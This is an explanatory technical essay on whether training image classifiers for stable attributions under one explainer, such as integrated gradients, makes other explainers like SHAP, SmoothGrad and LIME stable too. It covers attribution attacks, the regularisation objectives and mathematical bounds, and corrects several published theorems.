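# Does training a network for one stable explanation method stabilise the others?

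## What is stability training, and what does each explainer read from the network?

An explainer, or feature attribution method, gives each input feature of a machine-learning model a score for its part in the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and the scores for one image make up an attribution map, which software often draws as a heat map over the picture. A pathologist might use the map to find the region of a slide that led a network to report a tumour, and a lender might use the scores to find which entries in an application led to a refusal. In ordinary neural networks, two inputs that nobody could tell apart often get quite different scores even when the prediction is the same, yet such uses rely on the scores being similar. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that imperceptibly small changes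 to an image can shift the high scores to a different part of the picture without changing the predicted class.

An attribution map is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same. Much of the literature calls this stability "attributional robustness". Stability training tries to produce it by adding a term to the network's loss. The term usually concerns the maps of a single explainer, called the trained explainer. A held-out explainer is one used only to test the network after training. Transfer is a gain in stability on a held-out explainer, compared with the same network trained normally.

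Suppose a supplier tells an auditor that it trained its network for stable integrated gradients, but the auditor's tools compute SHAP values. Whether the auditor's SHAP maps will also be stable depends on what each explainer takes from the network and on what the training constrained, which differs considerably from what the phrase "stable integrated gradients" suggests.

### What the explainers compute

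Let $f(x)$ be the network's score for the predicted class on an input $x$ with $d$ features. Some explainers use the gradient of $f$ and others use only its values, and they evaluate these at quite different inputs.

| Explainer | What it takes from the network | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | slope of the class score | at the input |
| Integrated gradients | slopes | along a line from a baseline to the input |
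| SmoothGrad | slopes | at noisy copies of the input |
| GradSHAP | slopes | at random points on lines from many baselines |
| Grad-CAM | activations, and slopes with respect to them | at the last convolutional layer |
| LIME | outputs | at copies of the input with patches greyed out |
| SHAP | outputs | at copies with subsets of features replaced |

The input gradient, written $\nabla f(x)$, is a vector that holds the partial derivative of $f$ with respect to each of the $d$ features, and its map is the saliency map. Each entry gives the change in the score per unit change in one pixel, for vanishingly small changes. Everything comes from a single point, and that makes the map jumpy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, moved an image along a segment so short that its two ends look identical to a person, and plotted the derivatives for the three colour values of one pixel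 along the way. The network classified every image on the segment correctly, yet the derivatives swung strongly even when measured against the largest entry of the whole gradient.

A slope at one point can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only thing that raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), starts from a baseline $b$, for images usually an all-black picture, and accumulates the slopes along the straight line from there to the input:

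$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the score is 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, a property called completeness. The training objectives discussed later rely heavily on this property. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line.

SmoothGrad deals with the jumpiness by averaging. It adds random noise to the input $n$ times and takes the mean of the input gradients:

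$$\mathrm{SmoothGrad}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps, and that using more than about 50 samples made little visible difference. This noise is much larger than the perturbations attackers use, so SmoothGrad takes its slopes from a much wider neighbourhood than the one an attack stays within.

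GradSHAP, or GradientSHAP, extends integrated gradients to many baselines. Its core is what Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, call expected gradients:

$$\mathrm{GradSHAP}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{b \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f(b + \alpha(x-b))}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Each draw picks one baseline $b$ from the dataset $D$ and one random point on the line from $b$ to the input, so the average over draws is IG averaged over baselines. *X-CAL* (2026), a paper on fluid mechanics, writes out this sampling estimator and identifies it with the one in GradientSHAP implementations. Captum, a library of explainers for the PyTorch framework, describes a version in its *attribution algorithms* that first adds Gaussian noise to the input, as SmoothGrad does.

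GradSHAP is easily confused with SHAP. It approximates SHAP values by assuming that the features are independent and that the model is roughly linear between baseline and input. Captum and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) both state these assumptions. Neither holds for deep networks applied to images, because the networks are not linear over that range and neighbouring pixels are not independent. An auditor who "uses SHAP" on a neural network may be running the gradient-based estimate, since the SHAP software library offers it as GradientExplainer. The distinction matters a great deal for transfer because GradSHAP is closely related to the trained explainer, while SHAP itself does not use gradients.

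Grad-CAM works inside the network. The last convolutional layer of an image classifier holds a stack of coarse grids of activations, the feature maps $A^1, \dots, A^K$, which still keep track of where in the picture something is. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each grid by the average slope of the class score with respect to its cells, add the grids up, and keep the positive part:

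$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \mathrm{GradCAM}(x) = \max\!\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right),$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells. In the older VGG and AlexNet networks the grid is 14 by 14, so the map is a blurry one even after software enlarges it to the size of the picture. Two things can make it move, the activations and the weights $\alpha_k$. In one common design the network averages each feature map to a single number and passes these numbers through one linear layer. There the weights equal the fixed weights of that layer, up to a constant factor, and only the activations can move. For such a network the "Grad" in Grad-CAM contributes nothing that varies with the input.

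LIME and SHAP treat the network as a black box. For LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut the image into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), grey out random selections of them, and record the network's output each time. They then fit a linear model $g$ to those outputs:

$$\min_{g}\ \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

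Here $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which patches remain, $z$ is the resulting image, $D$ is a distance, and $\pi_x$ gives samples close to the original more weight. The term $\Omega$ limits the number of patches with a non-zero coefficient, and the coefficients are the explanation. Greying out a patch changes many pixels by a large amount, so even LIME's nearest samples differ from the original by far more than an imperceptible perturbation. The masks are also random, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different explanations.

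SHAP rests on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, let the features be the players. With $F$ the set of all features and $v(S)$ the expected output when only the features in $S$ have known values, the score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

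The Shapley value of feature $i$ is the change in output when that feature is added, averaged over all possible orders of adding the features. A network needs a complete input, so the software fills the gaps with values drawn from the data or, more crudely, with averages. The number of subsets doubles with every feature, so practical versions sample them. Kernel SHAP, which Captum's *KernelShap* implements, obtains the values from LIME's regression by changing the weights. A mask that keeps $m$ of $M$ features gets weight $(M-1)/\big[\binom{M}{m}m(M-m)\big]$. With five features, that is 0.2 for masks that keep one or four of them and 0.067 for masks that keep two or three. Nearly empty images therefore count as much as nearly complete ones, whereas LIME favours the nearly complete. Sundararajan and colleagues worried that such mixtures of input and baseline may be unlike anything in the training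 data and so produce odd attributions.

Their paper also has a small example relevant to the auditor, using $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. At the input $(1,3)$, IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller of the two, while the Shapley rule gives each feature one half. GradSHAP with that single baseline and no added noise gives the same result as IG, so it disagrees with the Shapley values it is supposed to estimate. Between the nearby inputs $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, the IG map flips completely, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, while the Shapley scores stay at one half each.

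The auditor should worry about the reverse case, where IG scores are stable but SHAP scores are not, and it is just as easy to build. Let $f = x_1 + x_2$, plus a steep step of height 1 at $x_1 = 1$ that exists only where $x_2$ is below 0.1. Between the inputs $(0.99, 1)$ and $(1.01, 1)$ the IG scores barely change, because the straight lines from the origin reach $x_1 = 1$ only when $x_2$ is also near 1, well away from the step. SHAP evaluates the function at $(x_1, 0)$, where the step does exist, so its scores jump from $(0.99, 1)$ to $(1.51, 0.5)$. The definitions alone therefore do not guarantee that the supplier's promise also holds for SHAP. If it does hold in practice, the reason must be how training affects the whole function.

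### The attribution attack

Random noise is a weak test of stability, since a map can survive nearly every small change and still collapse under a particular one. The standard test is therefore an attribution attack, a search for the worst small change. Ghorbani and colleagues set it up as an optimisation problem. With $A(x)$ the attribution map and $\mathcal{D}$ a measure of how much two maps differ,

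$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{D}\big(A(x), A(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x).$$

The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel; a typical limit is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attacker computes how $\mathcal{D}$ changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases $\mathcal{D}$, and clips any change that exceeds the limit. The attacker repeats this, 300 times in their experiments, and keeps the image with the largest $\mathcal{D}$ among those the network still assigns to the original class. Three choices of $\mathcal{D}$ recur in the literature. The top-$k$ attack lowers the scores of the $k$ pixels that originally ranked highest, the mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and the targeted attack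 concentrates the scores in a region the attacker picks.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and prescribed the entire map. They minimised

$$\|A(x+\delta) - A^{\text{target}}\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|^2,$$

where $g$ is the vector of all class outputs, and in this way gave a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a photograph of a cat. Over 100 images for each of six explainers, on a VGG-16 network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, no predicted class changed and the median shift in the outputs was around one thousandth. The second term matters more than it may seem. Under the weaker condition that only the class must survive, the attacker may drag the network's confidence down a long way, and then a different map could be a perfectly honest report of a different computation.

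Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, base their criticism of the usual definition on this point. They want to count two inputs as similar only if the scores for the predicted class are also close, and they argue that a test of an explainer should not depend on how robust the network is. Both proposals seem right for someone grading explainers, but only the first is worth keeping for the auditor. Stability training changes the network and not the explainer's formula, so a measure that removed the network's contribution would remove the effect under study.

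Most image networks use the ReLU activation, $\max(0,t)$, which makes these attacks harder to run. ReLU makes $f$ piecewise linear, so input space divides into a huge number of cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell and changes only in jumps at the borders. The gradient's own derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. An attacker who differentiates the saliency map with respect to a pixel gets zero, even when the map is highly unstable. With IG, automatic differentiation picks up only the effect of the factor $(x_i - b_i)$ and misses the jumps along the line.

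The way round it is to replace ReLU, during the search, with a smooth lookalike:

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(t) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(1 + e^{\beta t}\right).$$

Softplus differs from ReLU by at most $\log 2/\beta$, and its second derivative has a peak of height $\beta/4$ where ReLU has its kink. With $\beta = 10$, the gap is at most 0.07 and the peak is 2.5. A large $\beta$ keeps the copy close to the ReLU network but makes the peaks so narrow that the search easily misses them, while a small $\beta$ gives the search a helpful signal about a slightly different network. The attacker finds the perturbation on the softplus copy and then tests it on the original ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues both report that it still works there. The swap also has some theoretical support for IG. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution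 Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that the IG maps of ReLU networks coincide with those of their softplus approximations. This agreement must hold in the limit of large $\beta$, because at any finite $\beta$ the two networks have slightly different outputs, and each network's IG scores must add up to the difference between its outputs at the input and at the baseline.

A failed attack is thus ambiguous. The map may be stable, or the attacker may have chosen a poor $\beta$.

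### Measuring how far a map has moved

The experiments mostly use three measures. Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that are still among the $k$ highest after the perturbation. Kendall's tau is the number of pixel pairs that keep their order minus the number that swap, divided by the total number of pairs, so it runs from 1 for an identical ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Cosine distance between two maps $a$ and $b$ is $1 - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\|b\|}$, which is zero if they point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. The example below uses an invented image of five pixels under two different attacks.

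| Map | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Top-2 intersection | Kendall's tau | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | | | |
| Attack A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Attack B | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 50% | 0.8 | 0.05 |

Under attack A, pixels 1 and 2 trade places, and so do pixels 3 and 5. The top two still contain the same pixels, so the first measure doesn't change, but four of the ten pairs have swapped and tau falls to $(6-4)/10$. Under attack B, pixel 2 drops just below pixel 3. Only one pair has swapped, but pixel 3 has replaced pixel 2 in the top two. Attack B is therefore worse by the first measure, and attack A is worse by tau. Both measures are valid, because attack A matters to a reader who uses the whole ranking but not to one who looks only at the brightest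 spots.

Some papers use Spearman's rank correlation in place of tau. It gives higher values than tau on both attacks above, 0.5 and 0.9. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) dropped it in *Robust Attribution Regularization* because, on their photographs of flowers and traffic signs, it was often high for maps that looked plainly different. Top-$k$ intersection is above zero even for unrelated maps, which share $k/d$ of their top pixels by chance. For the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, with 784 pixels and $k = 100$, that is about 13 percent.

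### What the training objectives constrain

Each objective below adds a term to the ordinary classification loss $\ell(x)$, which penalises a wrong or hesitant prediction on a training image $x$. $N(x)$ is the set of images within the permitted perturbation of $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is one of them. The natural comparison is adversarial training, which has no term for explanations. It minimises the average of $\max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \ell(\tilde{x})$, the highest loss on any perturbed copy of $x$.

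Robust Attribution Regularization (RAR), the method of Chen and colleagues, is what a supplier would most likely mean by training for stable integrated gradients. Its first version, IG-NORM, minimises the average of

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \big\| \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to \tilde{x}) \big\|_1 .$$

The quantity inside RAR's norm differs from an auditor's IG map in two ways. It is the IG of the loss rather than of a class score, and its path runs from the image $x$ to its perturbed neighbour $\tilde{x}$, a few grey levels away, rather than starting from a black picture. The two are still loosely connected. If the map of $\tilde{x}$ were computed along a bent path, from black to $x$ and then from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$, the contributions of the two legs would add up. The second leg would be the change in the map, which is exactly what RAR penalises. But real IG maps use a straight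 line from black to $\tilde{x}$, and RAR does not directly constrain the slopes along that line.

The norm in the objective has a purpose. By completeness the entries of $\mathrm{IG}^\ell(x \to \tilde{x})$ sum to $\ell(\tilde{x}) - \ell(x)$. If one penalised that plain sum, with $\lambda = 1$, the objective would collapse into adversarial training, and large positive and negative attributions could cancel without cost. The sum of absolute values forbids the cancelling. A second version, IG-SUM-NORM, keeps both ingredients and minimises the average of

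$$\max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} \Big\{ \ell(\tilde{x}) + \beta\, \big\| \mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x \to \tilde{x}) \big\|_1 \Big\},$$

which amounts to adversarial training with an attribution penalty on top (this $\beta$ is a weight, unrelated to the one in softplus). If one approximates the integral by its first term only, the attribution penalty becomes a penalty on the size of the loss gradient at $x$. For a network with a single layer the distinction between adversarial training and IG-NORM disappears. In deep networks the optimisation struggled: on MNIST the classification loss typically settled around 1 while the attribution term stayed between 10 and 20, and deeper networks made the training unstable. Whatever RAR achieves, it does not achieve it by driving its penalty anywhere near zero.

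Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, constrain something that does not look like stability at all. Their method, ART, pushes the input gradient of the correct class to resemble the image itself. The justification is a triangle inequality. If the gradient at every nearby point is close to the image at that point, then the gradients at two nearby points must be close to each other:

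$$\max_{\delta}\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \ \le\ 2\max_{\delta}\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \varepsilon .$$

The loss ART minimises replaces these distances with cosine distances and contrasts the correct class with the runner-up. Let $d_y$ be the cosine distance between the image and the gradient of the correct class, and $d_{i^*}$ the same distance for the runner-up class. The penalty is $\log(1 + e^{-(d_{i^*} - d_y)})$, which is 0.69 when both gradients are equally far from the image and falls to 0.13 when the correct class's gradient points in the same direction as the image and the runner-up's points in the opposite direction. The penalty therefore constrains the direction of the input gradient. During training, ART searches near each training image for the neighbour $\tilde{x}$ where the penalty is largest, then minimises both the penalty and the classification loss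 there. Softplus replaces ReLU in the penalty only.

In the inequality above, alignment is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient is perfectly stable, yet that gradient need not look like any picture. The switch to cosine distance also weakens the argument, because cosine distance ignores length: a gradient could double in size between two neighbouring inputs without increasing the penalty. *FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) also points out that a pixel with value zero adds nothing to the alignment, whatever its gradient.

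Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR) goes after curvature, meaning how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The measure of curvature is the input Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives with respect to the pixels, and its largest eigenvalue gives the fastest change in any direction. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, add that eigenvalue to the loss:

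$$\ell(x) + \beta s \max_i \xi_i, \qquad \xi_i \text{ the eigenvalues of } \tilde{H}_x = W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W^\top .$$

Here $\beta$ and $s$ set the strength and scale of the penalty, $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $W$ holds the slopes of the logits, the class scores before the network converts them into probabilities. The method needs little compute because it applies the constraint at the training images themselves and doesn't search for a worst neighbour.

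The matrix $\tilde{H}_x$ approximates the Hessian of the loss. The logits of a ReLU network have zero second derivative inside each cell, so all the curvature in $\tilde{H}_x$ comes from converting the logits into probabilities, and the matrix omits the jumps in the gradient at the cell borders. With two classes, its largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\,\|w_1 - w_2\|^2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the slopes of the two logits. Training can shrink this eigenvalue by bringing the slopes closer together. This flattens the difference between the logits and should make the gradients vary less over some distance, which is a reason to expect the stability to transfer to other explanation methods. Training can also shrink the eigenvalue by making the network more confident, since $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at 99 percent. The slopes need not change in that case, so it gives no reason to expect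 transfer.

Ivankay and colleagues put the whole family into one formula. Their framework, FAR, penalises the change in the map directly:

$$\ell(x) + \lambda \max_{\tilde{x} \in N(x)} d_s\big[A(\tilde{x}), A(x)\big],$$

for any attribution map $A$ and any dissimilarity $d_s$ that one can differentiate. IG-NORM is the special case in which $A$ is IG with the image $x$ as its own baseline, so that $A(x)$ is zero, and ART's penalty also fits with a suitable choice of $A$ and no target map. The two methods they propose, AAT and AdvAAT, use ordinary IG from a black baseline and a loss based on the Pearson correlation between the two maps, which is 0 for perfect correlation, 0.5 for none and 1 for perfect opposition. AAT takes the classification loss at the clean image, while AdvAAT takes it at the perturbed one, as adversarial training does. Of the objectives discussed here, these two come closest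 to what the supplier's sentence says. They constrain the pattern of the very map an auditor would draw with IG, at the worst neighbour the search can find, and so indirectly the slopes along the whole line from black to the image. The search still needs second derivatives, which they take from softplus, and their own experiments show that the choice of its $\beta$ significantly changes the measured robustness.

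Erion and colleagues use a related technique that is easy to mistake for stability training. They train networks to produce smooth expected-gradients maps by penalising differences between the scores of adjacent pixels. This makes a single map less speckled, but it does not compare the maps of two inputs, so it is not stability training in the sense used here. A supplier might well still describe a product trained this way as having "smooth explanations".

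None of the four methods gives an auditor direct evidence about SHAP. They could be linked by the network's geometry, which is the shape of the function from input to output, especially its slope and curvature around the data. Dombrowski and colleagues trace the fragility of gradient maps to this shape. The gradient at a point is perpendicular to the surface of inputs that share the same output, so if a tiny step along that surface sharply changes the gradient's direction, the surface must bend sharply there. On the changed-geometry hypothesis, stability training makes the function flatter or less curved around the data, so held-out explainers that depend on the same region also become more stable. On the masking hypothesis, training satisfies its penalty in some easier way, without a matching change in the geometry. The gain is limited to one explainer or one kind of attack, and a held-out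 explainer is as easy to disturb as before.

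## When does a stable gradient guarantee that another explainer is stable?

Stability training can help a held-out explainer only by changing the parts of the function which that explainer uses, and these parts differ between explainers. With two features, the baseline, say $(0,0)$, and the input are opposite corners of a rectangle. The input gradient is the slope at the input's corner. Integrated gradients averages slopes along the diagonal between the baseline and the input, SmoothGrad averages them over a cloud of points around the input, and SHAP with this baseline compares the outputs at all four corners. With $d$ features the rectangle becomes a box with $2^d$ corners, and the diagonal touches only two of them.

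Suppose an attacker moves the input by a vector $\delta$ of length at most $e$ (all lengths are Euclidean). The largest possible change in the attribution map then depends on up to three numbers. The slope bound $L$ is the greatest length of the gradient in some region. The curvature bound $B$ is the most the gradient can change there per unit of distance. The output bound $F$ is the largest absolute value of $f$. In the table, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $R$ is the largest gap between a pixel and its baseline value.

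| Explainer | What must be small | Where | How far the map can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | curvature | within $e$ of the input | $Be$ |
| Integrated gradients | slope and curvature | between the lines from the baseline to the two inputs | $(L + RB/2)\,e$ |
| SmoothGrad, and LIME with Gaussian noise | curvature, slope or output | across the noise cloud | the smallest of $Be$, $0.8Le/\sigma$ and $2Fe/\sigma^2$ |
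| SHAP with a fixed baseline | slope | around every masked input | $2Le$ for each score |
| LIME with image patches | slope | around every masked input | $2Le$ for each score, if the patches stay fixed and all masks have equal weight |
| Grad-CAM | slope of the last layer's activations | within $e$ of the input | no bound from $f$ alone |

### The input gradient

The first row follows from the definition of $B$. If the gradient changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance everywhere within $e$ of the input, then

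$$\|\nabla f(x+\delta) - \nabla f(x)\| \le Be .$$

The bound has to hold throughout that ball, not only at the input. Wang and colleagues justify their curvature penalty with an inequality of this form, but they take $B$ from the Hessian at $x$ alone. Their inequality comes from a first-order expansion, so it is reliable only for very small shifts. For example, a single ReLU unit, $f(x) = \max(0,x)$, has zero second derivative at $x=-0.001$, but a shift of 0.002 can change its gradient from 0 to 1. A ReLU network has no finite $B$ in any ball where its gradient jumps. The softplus version of this unit with $\beta = 10$ has $B = 2.5$, so the same shift changes its gradient by at most 0.005.

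It would be convenient if a bound on the slope did the same job, because adversarial training is, to first order, a penalty on the size of the loss gradient. Wang and colleagues state such a result as their first theorem: if the slope near $x$ is at most $L$, the saliency map's own rate of change is at most of order $L$. With $x^*$ the worst neighbour, their proof arrives at

$$\frac{\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(x^*)\|}{\|x - x^*\|} \le \frac{2L}{\|x-x^*\|}$$

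and concludes that the rate is proportional to $L$. But the distance on the right can be as small as one likes, so the right-hand side has no upper limit. The function $f(x) = 0.001\sin(1000x)$ is a counterexample. Its gradient is $\cos(1000x)$, which never exceeds 1 in size, yet it goes from 1 at $x=0$ to $-1$ at $x = \pi/1000$, a distance of about 0.003. At its fastest the gradient changes at a rate of 1000. Replace 1000 with a million (and 0.001 with a millionth) and the slope bound is still 1, while the gradient flips a thousand times sooner.

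Only the theorem's bound on the numerator still holds, because a gradient never longer than $L$ cannot move by more than $2L$. This limits how much the raw scores can change, but it is of little use for predicting the measures that experiments use. Dividing $f$ by ten divides $L$, $B$, $F$ and every bound in the table by ten, but leaves top-$k$ intersection, Kendall's tau and cosine distance unchanged. For those measures, the movement matters only relative to the magnitude of the map. If a map of length $a$ moves by $m < a$, its direction turns by an angle whose sine is at most $m/a$. The top $k$ pixels are sure to remain the top $k$ only if the gap between the $k$-th score and the next one exceeds twice the largest change in any score. A network trained to have very small gradients may therefore have a small bound on raw movement and still have a ranking that an attacker can change.

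### Integrated gradients and GradSHAP

Write $G(x)$ for the average gradient on the line from the baseline $b$ to $x$, so that $\mathrm{IG}(x)$ is $(x-b)$ times $G(x)$, entry by entry. The shift changes both factors:

$$\mathrm{IG}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{IG}(x) = \delta \odot G(x+\delta) + (x-b)\odot\big(G(x+\delta) - G(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The first term has length at most $Le$. For the second, compare the two lines point by point. They start together at the baseline and drift apart, and at fraction $\alpha$ of the way they are $\alpha e$ apart at most, so the gradients there differ by at most $B\alpha e$. Averaging over $\alpha$ gives $Be/2$, and multiplying by the largest entry of $x-b$ gives $RBe/2$. Together that is the bound in the table. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a black baseline, $R$ is at most 1.

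This needs $L$ and $B$ to hold throughout a long thin triangle with its tip at the baseline, and very little of that triangle lies near the input. If an image has at least one white pixel and an attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels out of 255, only the last 3 percent of the line from black lies within 8 grey levels of the image. The gradient could be perfectly stable throughout that neighbourhood and still vary in any way along the other 97 percent. Wang and colleagues illustrate the resulting failure in two dimensions, with two neighbouring inputs on either side of a ridge in the output. The straight lines to them from the baseline run over quite different slopes.

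A slope bound alone does not guarantee that integrated gradients (IG) are stable either. The earlier example $\min(x_1,x_2)$ has slope 1 everywhere, but a shift of 0.014 can flip its IG map.

GradSHAP has one triangle for each baseline in the dataset, and its bound is the average of the bounds for the separate baselines. Training against a black baseline directly covers only the line from that baseline to the input, so GradSHAP has no automatic guarantee, even though it is closely related to the trained explainer.

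### What averaging over noise adds

If the curvature is at most $B$ across the whole noise cloud, moving the input by a distance $e$ changes every gradient in SmoothGrad's average by at most $Be$, so the average also changes by at most $Be$. But the cloud extends well beyond the region an attacker can reach. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With noise of 15 percent of the pixel range, a typical noisy copy is at a distance of about 58 from the original, while an attacker who changes every value by 8 grey levels moves the image by only about 12. A training method that searches only the attacker's neighbourhood therefore never evaluates the network where SmoothGrad does.

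SmoothGrad does have a guarantee of its own, which holds however curved the network is. Wang and colleagues observe that averaging the gradients of $f$ over the noise is the same as blurring $f$ first and then taking one gradient. With $f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(x+\epsilon)]$ for the blurred function, SmoothGrad is $\nabla f_\sigma(x)$, and its stability depends on the curvature of $f_\sigma$:

$$\nabla^2 f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\epsilon\epsilon^\top - \sigma^2 I)\,f(x+\epsilon)\big].$$

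No derivative of $f$ appears on the right-hand side. Since $f$ lies between $-F$ and $F$, each of the two terms contributes at most $F\sigma^2$, and the curvature of $f_\sigma$ is at most $2F/\sigma^2$. This bound is their second theorem, and unlike the first, it holds as stated, including for ReLU networks.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for photographs. Let $f$ be a probability, so that $F=1$, and let $\sigma = 0.15$. The theorem then allows the map to change by up to 89 per unit of distance between inputs. But a SmoothGrad map of such a function has length at most about $0.8F/\sigma = 5.3$, so two maps can be at most 10.6 apart. The bound is therefore informative only for input shifts shorter than 0.12, which is less than a tenth of a grey level per value in a 224-by-224 colour image.

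A bound that uses the slope lies between the curvature bound and the output bound. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021), which links SmoothGrad to LIME, states that SmoothGrad moves by at most $Le/(2\sigma)$. The proof is missing a factor of two because it uses the total variation distance between two distributions where it needs twice that distance. The function $f(x)=|x|$ is a counterexample. Its steepest slope is 1, but its SmoothGrad score changes at a rate of about $0.8/\sigma$ at $x=0$, faster than the $0.5/\sigma$ that the theorem allows. The correct constant is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8, and $|x|$ attains it. A slope bound therefore limits how fast a SmoothGrad map can change, although it does not stop a saliency map from flipping. The corrected bound improves on the trivial limit of $2L$ only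 when $e$ is below $2.5\sigma$, which is again a fraction of a grey level per value on a full-size photograph.

All of this applies to the exact average. Software averages over perhaps 50 noisy copies of the image, which leaves a typical random error of up to $L/\sqrt{50}$, or $0.14L$, even without an attack. Reusing the same 50 noise patterns for every image removes the randomness, but the output bound no longer holds, because an average of 50 shifted copies of $f$ can be as sharply curved as $f$.

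Averaging over noise can also stabilise other explainers' maps. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) takes any explainer whose maps have length at most $M$, such as integrated gradients, and averages its maps over a ball of radius $r$ around the input. The balls around $x$ and $x+\delta$ overlap, and points in the overlap contribute equally to both averages. Let $V_S$ be the volume of one ball and $V_U$ the volume that lies in exactly one of the two. The averaged map $h$ then changes by at most $MV_U/V_S$, with no condition on curvature.

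Their next step turns this into a minimum for the cosine similarity of the two maps, $\|h\|/\sqrt{\|h\|^2 + M^2V_U^2/V_S^2}$, and here the formula is too generous. It treats the worst movement as one at right angles to $h$, when a movement tilted slightly backwards turns the map further. Take balls that overlap by half, and let the original map be $(1,0)$ in the overlap, $(0,1)$ in the rest of the first ball and $(0,-1)$ in the rest of the second. The two averages are $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$. Their cosine similarity is 0, while the formula gives a minimum of 0.58. The correct minimum is

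$$\sqrt{1 - \left(\frac{M V_U}{V_S\|h\|}\right)^2}$$

as long as the fraction is below 1, and there is none otherwise. Dimension works against this method too. For an image of 784 pixels, a shift of only 1/28 of the radius already leaves the balls with an overlap of 62 percent, and the averaged map may move by $0.77M$.

### SHAP and the corners of the box

SHAP with a fixed baseline uses outputs only, so curvature drops out of the bound and slope takes its place. Keep a subset $S$ of the features and set the rest to the baseline, once for $x$ and once for $x+\delta$. The two masked inputs differ only in the features kept, so they are at most $e$ apart, and their outputs differ by at most $Le$ if the slope between them is at most $L$. A Shapley score is a weighted average of differences $v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)$ with weights that add up to one. Both outputs in each difference can move by $Le$,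 in opposite directions, so

$$|\phi_i(x+\delta) - \phi_i(x)| \le 2Le .$$

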